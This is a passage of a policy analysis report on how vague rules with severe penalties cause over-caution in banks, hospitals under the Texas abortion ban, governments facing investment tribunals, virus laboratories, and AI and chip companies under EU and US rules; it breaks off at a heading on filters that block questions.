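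Banks call this practice de-risking, and its causes are disputed. According to Thomson Reuters, the US Treasury named profitability as the main cause in a 2023 strategy paper and listed unclear regulatory expectations among several others. The law firm Davis Polk objected in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that the Treasury was playing down the government's role. LexBlog published a similar criticism, calling the Treasury's explanation arguably circular.

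Galasso and Luo's model shows the circularity, because in it fear of liability works by making a customer unprofitable. A bank that doesn't know how much checking its regulator expects must either pay for extensive checks or accept a higher risk of a fine. Either choice can make a small account unprofitable, and the bank will then truthfully say that it closed the account for that reason. The BNP Paribas fine made the penalty for a violation look much larger, but it didn't make the sanctions any less clear. Banks were unsure how thoroughly they had to check their customers, and the trade figures reflect both that uncertainty and the penalty.

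A newer American case began with an executive order in May 2026. *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in June that regulators would not require banks to verify their customers' citizenship, but that it was unclear how new guidance would change what regulators expected, especially of smaller banks. Later that month, *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported that banks had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in recent months. Experts thought the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies, but their opinion does not establish why any particular account was closed.

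Turning customers away may also become risky for banks. They have dropped doubtful customers because that was the safe choice. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has now promised to act against discriminatory account closures, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*. If regulators can punish a bank for refusing a customer as well as for accepting one, closing the account no longer removes the risk, and the bank has less reason to do it.

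### Emergency care under the Texas abortion ban

Many doctors in Texas face both a vague rule and a severe penalty. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, a near-total state ban took effect, with an exception to save the patient's life or protect a major bodily function. The Texas Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, explains in *Texas Women* that at least three other state abortion laws were also in force, with conflicting definitions, and that nobody knew the exact limits of the exception. A doctor who misjudged them risked prosecution and the loss of a medical licence.

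Doctors said the vague language and strict penalties of Texas's abortion ban together left them unsure when they could act, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Republicans seek to clarify when doctors can intervene under abortion bans* (2025). One danger was that a hospital would wait until a patient was close to death. The Public's Radio's *New Texas law aims to save lives* cites an investigation that found rising rates of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, among pregnant women under the ban. We would expect such a rise if doctors were delaying treatment, but it doesn't show whether they delayed because the ban's exception was unclear or because they thought it was narrow.

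Supporters of the ban disagreed about what had gone wrong. State senator Bryan Hughes, a sponsor of an earlier Texas abortion law, told Michigan Public (2025) that most hospitals and doctors were getting it right but a few were not. Live Action News, an anti-abortion outlet, said the law had always been clear and the Texas Medical Board had clarified it further, and it blamed inconsistent hospital policies for women's deaths. Texas Right to Life said the Board had gone for years without giving clear guidance and had left doctors unsure what to do.

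Hospitals' lawyers could easily disagree about an uncertain rule, as the law students did in the experiment, so inconsistent hospital policies do not prove that the law was clear. A hospital can also shift the consequences of its caution onto others, as DuPont did. If its lawyers tell doctors to wait, the hospital avoids a legal risk by exposing the patient to a medical one.

Hughes went on to sponsor the Life of the Mother Act, which Texas passed in 2025. It gives a single definition of a medical emergency, and the Texas Medical Board teaches doctors in a training course that they need not delay or withhold necessary treatment. The danger to the patient no longer has to be "imminent", doctors may discuss abortion with patients and colleagues while deciding on treatment, and the state must prove that a doctor broke the law. The Act does not widen the exception. As GPB notes, abortion remains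 illegal in cases of rape, incest or fatal fetal abnormality.

These limits help separate a chilling effect from the ban's intended effect. If a doctor refuses to end a pregnancy in which the fetus cannot survive but the patient is in no danger, the law is working as written. But if a doctor delays treatment that the exception allows, the patient loses lawful care. Hughes and the ban's critics agree that the law should protect the mother's life, so both can count this as a loss, even though they disagree about whether preventing other abortions avoids a harm.

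The Act comes close to testing the effect of clarity alone, because it restated the line and left steep penalties in place. In the railway example with a fixed penalty, a clearer line moves the railway back towards the best level. Clearer wording should therefore restore much of the lost care if doctors believe it has settled the question. The test is imperfect because the Act also put the burden of proof on the state, which makes a mistaken conviction less likely.

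Mary Ziegler, a law professor who studies abortion law, predicted that the Act would reassure some doctors, while the more risk-averse would still find it too unclear given the penalties (Jefferson Public Radio, *New Texas law aims to save lives*, 2025). The Texas Medical Association was more optimistic. Its magazine's account of the session, *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (Ridge, 2025), said that the Act provided the clarity physicians had sought.

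There is little evidence on what doctors have done since then. Damla Karsan, a Houston obstetrician who had taken part in two legal challenges to the ban, told Kiowa County Press that medical professionals were still hesitant to provide care in most cases. She also said she could not offer patients the full range of options, but the ban would prevent that even if every doctor understood it perfectly. A better test would compare how long hospitals waited to treat the same kinds of emergencies before and after the Act.

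## Have governments dropped lawful policies for fear of an outside tribunal?

Governments can also face an outside enforcer. About 2,350 bilateral investment treaties were in force in 2018, and most of them let foreign investors take a government to an international tribunal (Berge and Berger, *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*). Critics say these treaties cause regulatory chill, in which a government fails to adopt or keep a lawful policy because it fears a claim before such a tribunal. Researchers have studied regulatory chill for two decades, and it is the closest measured case of governments facing an enforcer they do not control.

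### How an investor sues a state

An investment treaty between two countries protects each country's companies when they invest in the other. A company that thinks its host government has broken the treaty can start a case without help from its own government, a right local firms don't have. The investor usually picks one arbitrator, the state picks another, and those two choose the third, as Tobin explains in *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements* (2018).

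A state that loses before a tribunal owes the investor money, but it does not have to repeal the policy. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, call this a "breach and pay" system.

Most investment treaties promise investors "fair and equitable treatment" and compensation for expropriation. "Fair and equitable treatment" does not specify how much a government may change its rules after an investor has arrived. When the tobacco company Philip Morris sued Uruguay, the tribunal reasoned that a cigarette maker should have expected stricter rules, but a tribunal might not reason the same way about a mining company. Expropriation is also vague, because it can include regulation that makes a business much less valuable even though the company still owns it. A treaty between the United States and Colombia exempts non-discriminatory health,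 safety and environmental rules from counting as expropriation "except in rare circumstances", which it does not list.

Earlier rulings are a weak guide because tribunals do not have to follow them. The American investor Ronald Lauder and his Dutch company brought separate cases over the same Czech television station under two similarly worded treaties. Berge and Berger note that the tribunals reached opposite conclusions.

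A case is expensive even for a state that wins. Governments spend almost $5 million on average defending a case at the World Bank's arbitration centre. In 159 public awards up to January 2012, investors received an average of about $16 million, which a rich state can easily afford. But a tribunal ordered Ecuador to pay the oil company Occidental almost $1.8 billion, roughly the size of the country's health budget. The Uruguay case took more than five years and cost the two sides over $28 million in total, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Trade and Investment*. Uruguay probably could not have defended itself without money from Michael Bloomberg, the American billionaire. States also tend to attract less foreign investment after investors sue them.

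### Janeba's model

*Regulatory Chill and the Effect of Investor State Dispute Settlements* (Janeba, 2016) shows how vague law and fallible tribunals can make a government regulate too little. In the model, a foreign firm has already built its plant, and the government decides whether to regulate it. Regulation would reduce the firm's profit, but an unregulated plant does harm worth z to the host country.

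In Janeba's model, the treaty is vague about when the government owes a regulated firm compensation. Janeba represents this vagueness as a probability, q, that circumstances will favour the firm. By the time the government acts, it and the firm both know whether compensation is due, but the tribunal does not, and it decides correctly only with probability θ. The losing side pays costs of c.

Chill can occur when the government owes nothing. If the firm sues anyway, it wins compensation M with probability 1 − θ, and otherwise it pays the costs. A groundless claim is therefore worth bringing when

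(1 − θ) × M > θ × c

The government expects such a claim to cost it (1 − θ) × (M + c), and it drops the policy if the harm z is smaller than that.

Suppose regulation would cost the firm $100 million, compensation would cover the whole loss, and the costs of a case are $10 million. (These numbers are not Janeba's.)

| Chance that the tribunal decides correctly | Firm's expected gain from a groundless claim | Policies that the government drops |
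|---|---|---|
| 60% | $34 million | Those worth less than $44 million |
| 80% | $12 million | Those worth less than $22 million |
| 90% | $1 million | Those worth less than $11 million |
| 95% | −$4.5 million | None |

As tribunals become more accurate, the chilling effect shrinks gradually and then disappears abruptly. Once accuracy passes about 91%, a groundless claim is no longer profitable, so the firm does not sue and the government regulates freely. As in Kaplow's model, fear of a mistaken sanction deters a permissible act, but here the firm that sues profits from the mistake.

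The same errors can make a government too bold. If the government does owe compensation and the tribunal is right 80% of the time, it expects a lawsuit to cost $88 million. It will therefore impose a policy worth $90 million without offering to pay, even though the policy costs the firm $100 million.

Janeba concludes that chill is a problem for the host country but not for the world. A government can always regulate and pay the firm, so it never drops a policy worth more to the country than the compensation. In the model, compensation never exceeds the firm's loss, so the firm would have lost more from any dropped policy than the country would have gained.

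This conclusion depends on the government caring about the harm as much as its citizens do. Berge and Berger point out that environmental damage falls mostly on a country's inhabitants, while an award comes out of the government's budget. If a government gave its citizens' gains only a tenth of their true weight, it would drop policies worth up to $220 million to them when facing an 80% accurate tribunal, including many worth more than the $100 million they cost the firm. Much the same happens when the benefits go to people in other countries, as when a state cuts its carbon emissions.

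In Janeba's model, the government also knows whether its policy is lawful. Real governments are often unsure, and the United States, Canada and Pakistan have all expressed surprise at claims against them. An unsure government may drop more policies than the model predicts.

### Before anyone sues

Legal scholars distinguish three kinds of chill by when they occur. Officials may avoid a policy before any dispute exists, hold back while an investor is threatening or pursuing a claim, or change course after a ruling. The first kind could be the most widespread, but it is the hardest to measure because a policy that nobody proposed leaves no record.

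Two studies of Canada asked officials directly and came to different conclusions. Canada is a useful case because investors have often challenged its health, safety and environmental rules under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). For *A Chilling Effect?*, Côté (2014) interviewed and surveyed the federal regulators who write such rules, and found only weak support for regulatory chill. According to Côté's later summary, only 12% of them were aware of any threatened investment dispute. Among those who knew of NAFTA investment disputes, 42% said the disputes had no influence on their work. Regulators paid more attention to scientific advances, US standards and the World Trade Organization, where only states can bring cases. Canadian rules also became stricter and more comprehensive between 1998 and 2013.

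Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials in Ontario, and concluded that regulatory chill was real. They summarize their findings in *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, published by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank. A lawyer in an environment-related ministry described checking up to four proposals a year against trade and investment agreements. In another large province, a team of a dozen people made hundreds of checks a year. A former federal adviser said that an early NAFTA claim by the US company Ethyl had "really spooked officials", who came to expect Canada to lose any case.

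The two findings may be compatible. Regulators may know nothing about investment tribunals because government lawyers deal with them, and those lawyers may change a proposal before the minister learns that a tribunal was a concern. One former political adviser told Van Harten and Scott that the average minister would probably deny any chill, while an honest government lawyer would admit to it. Rising standards do not rule out chill, since they might have risen faster without the treaties.

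But the interviews do not show how many lawful policies Ontario lost. States sign investment treaties partly to restrain themselves, and some of the proposals that lawyers altered may have breached those treaties. The officials also described limits to their caution. Ontario banned the cosmetic use of pesticides in 2008 despite the risk of a claim, because the ban had strong political backing and overwhelming public support. Some officials called a settlement of 15 million Canadian dollars a "rounding error", but a former official disagreed, explaining that an environment ministry could not be responsible for imposing such a cost on the rest of the government. That reasoning fits the suspicion that people who decide for an organisation can be more cautious than the organisation needs to be.

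Officials must also know about a treaty before they can fear it. Berge and Berger cite interviews in Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan, where regulators took little account of treaty risks even though investors had sued each country several times.

### While a claim is pending

Once an investor threatens to sue, researchers can compare what a government planned with what it did. Despite a 1996 moratorium, Ghana let a small group of companies mine in protected forests after they threatened arbitration. People who were there reported that the government feared the damage a case would do to its reputation more than it feared losing. Indonesia similarly allowed open-pit mining in protected forests after threats from mining companies. But Canada and the United States kept bans on harmful chemicals while investors were challenging them.

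Such cases show that chill can happen, but not how often. Governments and investors have little reason to publicise a retreat, and researchers have tended to pick cases where they already knew a government had retreated.

Cigarette packaging provides better evidence because many countries were considering similar laws at the same time. In 2010 Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules, which required health warnings to cover 80% of each packet and allowed only one variety of each brand. The next year it challenged Australia's law on plain packaging. Voon and Mitchell recount in *Philip Morris vs. tobacco control* that the company lost both cases. The tribunal in the Australian case never ruled on plain packaging, because it found that Philip Morris had reorganised its business solely to gain access to the treaty it sued under. In the Uruguayan case, a majority of the tribunal ruled for Uruguay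 in July 2016.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *After Philipp Morris II the regulatory chill argument failed yet again* (2016) presented these results as a defeat for critics of the system. The results show that a state can defend a public health law and win, but other governments had to decide what to do during the years before the rulings. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it would have to manage the legal risks of plain packaging, and it did not bring the policy into force until Australia had won.

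*Information and risk*, a dissertation by the political scientist Carolina Moehlecke, measures this delay using monthly data on anti-smoking policies in 95 countries from 1973 to 2016. While the lawsuits were running, the policies that investors had challenged spread more slowly than comparable unchallenged policies. *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, a summary of Moehlecke's 2019 article, reports delays to two measures and no effect on related ones. A general loss of enthusiasm for tobacco control would probably have slowed the related measures too.

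Interviews suggested that governments with little experience of arbitration were waiting to see how the cases would go, much as medical device firms seem to have waited for litigation to finish. A short wait for a ruling that will settle the question can be sensible, although people continue to smoke in the meantime. The effect lasted longer in poorer countries. After the rulings, developed countries judged that they could bear the risk of a lawsuit and promptly adopted the policies, but developing countries did not. Uruguay's victory shows that the law probably favors governments, but a government that is sued still has to pay its lawyers.

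Tobin looked for the same fear in Latin American legislatures. In five of the twelve countries with usable records (Chile, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and Uruguay), the debates over new tobacco laws included worries about costly arbitration. In the other seven, Tobin found no legislators who worried that the laws would violate international treaties. Tobin concludes that such fears delayed or weakened packaging laws in a number of countries. But legislators who opposed a law for other reasons could also have used arbitration as an argument, and the transcripts do not always show who did so. Vytiaganets (2022), a thesis on post-Soviet states that had not fully carried out the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, found no direct evidence of regulatory chill. Worries about jobs, tax revenue and capital flight were a more likely explanation for their incomplete action.

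Berge and Berger looked beyond tobacco. They counted the environmental laws, regulations and policies that 112 countries issued each year from 1990 to 2017 and compared the counts with 855 investor claims. Overall, governments did not issue fewer when they had more claims pending. Governments did issue fewer in countries with exceptionally capable bureaucracies, a group that includes Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Countries with weaker bureaucracies issued more as claims accumulated.

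Berge and Berger had predicted the first of these results. A capable bureaucracy is more likely to hear about a claim, work out which other plans it might affect and put them on hold while lawyers assess the risk. They suggest that some of this chill may be sound risk management. A later version of the study, *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021), also found a stronger negative relationship between claims and regulation in states with more capable bureaucracies. Nobody had predicted that weaker states would regulate more. One possible explanation is that during a burst of regulation a government both passes more laws and provokes more claims.

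These results and the tobacco findings can both be true. The study counts a minor amendment and a major law equally, so a country could abandon one important measure and still issue as many rules as before. It also compares each country with itself over time, so it cannot detect a government that holds back because an investor has sued its neighbour.

### After the claim

Moehlecke and colleagues examined 809 cases that investors filed between 1987 and 2017 and found 371 in which the investor disputed a specific regulation. By 2018 states had abandoned 88 of those regulations, or 23.7%. The researchers counted a regulation as abandoned if it changed in the investor's favour in any way, including repeal, amendment, expiry and annulment by a domestic court. Another 167 regulations were still in place, and the researchers could not establish what had happened to the remaining 116. The table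 covers the 364 cases whose outcomes they list.

| Outcome of the case | Disputed regulations | Abandoned by 2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor won | 113 | 39 | 34.5% |
| Settled | 28 | 10 | 35.7% |
| State won | 98 | 20 | 20.4% |
| Discontinued | 14 | 3 | 21.4% |
| Still pending | 111 | 14 | 12.6% |

The total of 88 includes changes that don't count as chilling. When the investor won, the tribunal had found a breach of the treaty, so the state gave up a policy that it could lawfully keep only by paying. Some changes were also improvements. Indonesian agencies had issued overlapping mining permits because they did not share a map, and Indonesia fixed the problem after a mining company sued.

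Regulations most often disappeared by expiring. Argentina's 2002 emergency law, which accounts for 32 of the cases, lapsed in 2018. If all 32 are among the 88, excluding them lowers the share to about 17%. Argentina kept the law in force through 16 years of litigation, so its expiry is poor evidence that a government dropped a policy out of fear. There is also no comparison group to show how many of these regulations would have lapsed if nobody had sued.

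The 20 regulations that states abandoned after winning are the best candidates for lawful policies that a government dropped. But a state can win on jurisdiction, as Australia did, without any ruling on the policy itself. Fear of the tribunal is also a less obvious reason to drop a policy after a victory, although another investor could still bring a new case.

Moehlecke and colleagues think that states were often trying to keep the investor. Many multinational companies supply parts and services to local firms or buy from them. After an investor filed a claim, the country's trade in intermediate goods and services fell substantially, especially in the investor's own industry. A government might therefore drop a regulation to protect local suppliers, whatever the tribunal decided. The evidence that governments do this is weaker, since it consists of descriptive statistics and one illustrative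 case.

A lost case does not seem to discourage regulation more broadly. Berge and Berger found no drop in environmental rules in the year after a state lost, even in poor countries, where they had expected the largest effect.

### Climate policy

Recent work has concentrated on fossil fuels. To cut emissions, a state may have to cancel permits and contracts it has already granted. Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard (2026) warn in the Banque de France bulletin that the compensation owed to foreign investors could hold such policies back. They see a particular danger for emerging and developing economies, which have the most trouble financing the transition.

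A former climate minister of New Zealand acknowledged that the government had not moved more aggressively against oil and gas production partly because investors might bring claims, according to Tienhaara's submission on the fossil-fuel roadmap discussed at the COP30 climate conference. This is unusually direct evidence of chill before any dispute, because it comes from someone who took part in the decision. It does not show how much further the government would have gone, or whether the stronger measures would have been lawful without compensation.

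Some governments have begun to treat investment treaties as a problem. The Veblen Institute's *Unlocking the investment arbitration system to phase out fossil fuels* (2026) lists countries that have withdrawn from treaties or limited the treaties' protection of fossil-fuel investments. Arbitration was also on the agenda of an April 2026 conference in Colombia on moving away from fossil fuels.

Horn's *Investment Treaty Reform When Regulatory Chill Causes Global Warming* compares several remedies in an economic model. Exempting more regulation from compensation, or reducing the amount due, can address the problem of investments stranded by climate policy, but one of the two treaty partners might refuse. Abolishing investors' right to sue would reduce chill less effectively but would be easier for both to accept. *Thawing the "Regulatory Chill" Effects of ISDS Claims* proposes relying instead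 on existing doctrines of customary international law that support a state's right to regulate. That would avoid renegotiating thousands of treaties, but governments would still have to guess how each tribunal would apply the doctrines.

### How close is a tribunal to a catastrophe-preventing enforcer?

In both cases a government faces a decision-maker it cannot overrule, applying terms nobody has fully defined. The Ontario interviews are probably the most transferable evidence, because they describe how a bureaucracy reacts to an outside enforcer. After an early shock, officials set up internal checks, and caution becomes part of their routine work, which ministers seldom see.

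A tribunal awards money after the event, so a government that values a policy enough can keep it and pay. In Janeba's model, that option limits the chilling effect. An enforcer that instead blocked a policy by force, or dismantled the programme behind it, would remove that option, and fear of a mistake could deter even very valuable policies.

Other differences would make chill less likely. Investors can gain from a groundless claim, and a tobacco company can gain when countries it never sues delay their policies. An enforcer that acted on its own initiative would not have those motives. Investment treaties also cover many everyday government decisions, and one company brought a claim over parking meters in Vilnius. A mandate limited to large-scale disasters would not cover parking or cigarette packets.

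Governments also have some protection at present because a tribunal acts only if an investor brings a case, and an investor whose loss is small compared with the cost of a case may not bring one. An enforcer that looked for violations itself would remove that protection.

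## How have laboratories and AI developers reacted to unclear rules against catastrophe?

Some existing rules are meant to prevent rare and very large harms, so they are closer than investment treaties to the mandate of an enforcer that prevents catastrophes. The longest record of how people respond to such rules comes from American research on dangerous viruses.

### The 2014 pause on virus research

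In two 2011 studies, scientists enabled a bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, according to Discover magazine. Critics called such gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities, unacceptably dangerous. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories that handled anthrax, the US government stopped new funding for some of this research.

The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, according to the text published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. (MERS and SARS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) This standard is awkward because a scientist has to predict the result of an experiment before running it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, identified 18 projects that might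 qualify. It then asked the scientists in charge to judge whether the pause applied to their projects, according to an ASPR question-and-answer sheet. Discover reports that 21 studies lost funding.

Some of the orders covered much more than the experiments that had caused alarm. GBH's *Scientists fight for superbug research as U.S. pauses funding* (2014) quotes Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher whose stop-work order included surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. Another scientist worried about halting work during a MERS outbreak when researchers still had no small animal for studying the disease. Adapting the virus to mice would help them test treatments but would also make it more harmful to a mammal.

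Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the 2011 studies, told NPR (2014) that experiments the government had already approved would stop, and that other projects needed guidance from NIH on whether the pause covered them. If his group held back on those other projects and the pause did not apply to them, that would be a chilling effect. Stopping the approved experiments would not be one, because the government meant to stop work of that kind.

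All these scientists depended on NIH money and wanted a narrower pause, so their forecasts of damage to public health deserve some skepticism. The order to stop flu surveillance is harder to dismiss because it isn't a forecast.

The same definition also let disputed work continue. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an NIH committee decided which proposals counted as gain-of-function research. Some of the hybrid coronaviruses built in Wuhan later proved more harmful in mice carrying human genes. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, testified that the experiments had not met the definition, but some scientists dispute this. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, so its interest is opposite to Kawaoka's. Together, the two accounts suggest that the pause was too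 broad in some places and possibly too narrow in others, as we would expect from a vague test applied project by project.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. Some influenza and MERS studies were still on hold then.

### The executive order of May 2025

An executive order of 5 May 2025 set a much wider definition, covering research on any infectious agent or toxin that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to useful drugs. An institution that violates the order's terms can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years, and the government may hold it responsible for a violation by a single researcher. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, the order combines a vague legal standard with a penalty that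 jumps sharply once an institution violates it.

NIH issued its first notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), two days later. It told grant holders to look for potentially dangerous research, work out how to halt it safely, and comply with guidance "once established". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that NIH withdrew its instructions for the previous policy at the same time. As of 9 May, no other federal agency had told institutions how it would apply the order, so for a while laboratories faced a heavy penalty under a broad definition without working rules.

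In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for projects in certain foreign countries that met the definition and suspend those elsewhere. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. By its count, at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, and in a letter to the White House, an NIH official flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension.

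Treatment Action Group has a stake in tuberculosis funding, but NIH's account supports part of its complaint. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had identified projects that might fall under the definition, then judged which ones did and shortened the list. NIH called this inappropriate, and its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

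NIH therefore chose to suspend projects that its own specialists thought were outside the definition. Some suspensions may have been correct, since experiments that make tuberculosis bacteria resistant to drugs could meet it. Any mistaken suspensions were false positives rather than chilling effects, because NIH stopped the work and the scientists didn't abandon it out of fear. The episode probably still encouraged caution, because staff who had tried to draw the line narrowly received a public correction, and officials in that position learn that including too many projects is safer than including too few. Neither list would include an experiment that a scientist quietly dropped to comply with the May notice.

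### What a clear list of pathogens cost

A different set of American rules avoids most of this vagueness. Laws passed after the anthrax attacks of 2001 restrict who may possess and handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list. A laboratory can check whether a microbe is on the list, although there are some gaps in what the rules cover. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) notes that, for viruses, the rules cover synthetic genetic material only if it makes up a whole genome.

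The review *Pathogen Security* cites a suggestion by the scientists Casadevall and Relman that these rules might also harm research by holding back work on countermeasures, and so leave society more exposed.

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues tested whether restrictions on anthrax and Ebola had discouraged research. They counted papers on both pathogens before and after 2002, traced their coauthorships, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unrestricted bacterium. More papers appeared each year, more scientists wrote them, and new authors kept entering the field. Collaboration between institutions grew, although some anthrax work that did not require live, virulent bacteria involved fewer foreign partners.

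Each million dollars of US funding produced far fewer papers on these pathogens than before, making the research roughly two to five times as expensive. Authors also left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen among those studying *Klebsiella*.

It is hard to attribute either finding to the rules. Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence after the attacks, which could explain why output rose even if the rules were driving scientists away. A sudden increase in funding can also lower the number of papers per dollar, because some of the money pays for buildings and equipment and some goes to weaker projects. The study does rule out a general move away from research on the two pathogens. Its results are consistent with the idea that scientists stay with a restricted subject when they can tell what the rules require and somebody pays for compliance. But it can't show what they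 would have done without the extra money.

### AI products withheld from Europe

AI companies have often blamed legal uncertainty for keeping products out of the European Union. In June 2024 Apple postponed several features there, including its Apple Intelligence tools, and cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta said it would withhold its upcoming Llama models that handle images and text because Europe's regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

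Neither case was really about catastrophe. Meta and European regulators were mainly disputing at the time whether data protection law let Meta train models on Europeans' posts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already offering models that could interpret images in the EU, under the same laws. Meta had more to lose from a mistake, because it publishes its models for anyone to download and could not recall one that a regulator later found unlawful. But both companies were also lobbying for lighter rules, and withholding a popular product pressures the people who write them.

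The companies later went ahead with much of what they had held back. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts that May, after data protection authorities had issued an opinion that Meta read as accepting its approach. Meta seems to have been willing to do more once it had a clearer idea of what the law allowed. Yet its licence for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, still excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, so clarity on one law was not enough to end its restrictions there.

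The EU's AI Act comes closer to a rule against disasters. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is fairly clear, but the duties it triggers, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, are less precise standards. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice and promised more legal certainty to companies that signed it. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainties for developers. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

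xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and called other parts of the code harmful to innovation. At least one developer critical of the EU's AI Act therefore found the duties about catastrophe easier to accept than those about copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the whole code and kept releasing their main models in Europe that year.

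European companies also asked for a pause. The Commission ruled one out in July 2025, but in November it proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring. The duties for models with systemic risk stayed in place. Companies can sometimes get rules delayed by complaining that they are unclear, so they have a reason to complain whether or not they intend to hold anything back. The product delays are the best-documented European cases, but they are poor evidence that rules against catastrophe make companies hold back.

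### Did data centres drop customers they could keep?

The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips is a better test, because it combines a numerical limit with several unclear terms. The US export-control agency says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). That national-security aim is only indirectly about disasters, but the rule governs the computing power that developers need to train the most capable AI models.

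Companies had good reason to think that renting out this computing power was legal. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of past deployments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A firm that relied on the old advice might now wonder whether its deployments were legal even then.

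The rule applies when a supplier knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips. An operator below the limit can serve Chinese customers without this particular licence. But the limit applies to the combined total for "linked data centers", so an operator with several connected sites has to decide whether they count as one. The rule also covers later changes in use, so a lawful sale can lead to an unlawful use if the operator takes on more Chinese customers.

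Some sellers of Nvidia chips responded by refusing to supply neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's own policy before the rule was looser. It demanded that cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

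A ban on all Chinese customers goes further than the rule, but it makes sense for the seller. A seller can't easily check how much power each customer uses across a network of data centres, whereas "no Chinese customers" is simple to write into a contract. Like the polymer suppliers and correspondent banks, the seller keeps most of its business while someone else loses a customer. However, the report relies on two unnamed people and describes conditions for future sales, not how many operators dropped customers.

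Much of the retreat may also simply be compliance with the rules. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. If so, few large Chinese customers were permitted in the first place. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customers are, unless the buyer is American.

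Lenders have been cautious where the law is still unclear. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report from December, describes a loan of up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, an Indonesian computing company. The banks are asking whether its chips can legally enter the country, and the effort to bring in more lenders has stalled. Lenders are also asking whether another firm needs a licence for a site in South Korea that would serve a Chinese social media company. Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders were not retreating from the region, because lending to the right borrowers still pays well. Data-centre borrowing in Asia and the Pacific had reached $36.9 billion for the year by early December, 45% more than in 2025, but most of that came before the rule.

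AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a research firm's estimate that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. The estimate doesn't separate deals the rule forbids from those it allows, or postponed deals from lost ones. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites a Shanghai-based source who once managed a data-centre project in Malaysia and said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. The source also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need in order to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might have gone unbuilt even without the rule.

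Some of the business is moving elsewhere. Stan reports that sellers have put thousands of Nvidia's newer B300 chips on the market, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that Asian operators are looking for American customers instead. The chips will still be useful, so society loses less than the original customers do.

Malaysia's response to a separate blacklist shows that clear rules are much simpler to follow. When the United States blacklisted seven companies for allegedly diverting chips, Malaysian authorities advised data centre operators not to host or serve them, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Operators can follow that advice without turning away anyone else.

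Suppliers seem to have demanded that operators give up permitted customers, but nobody has counted how many did. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until January. Some of the caution may be a short wait for answers, like the pause among medical device firms during litigation.

### Filters that block questions

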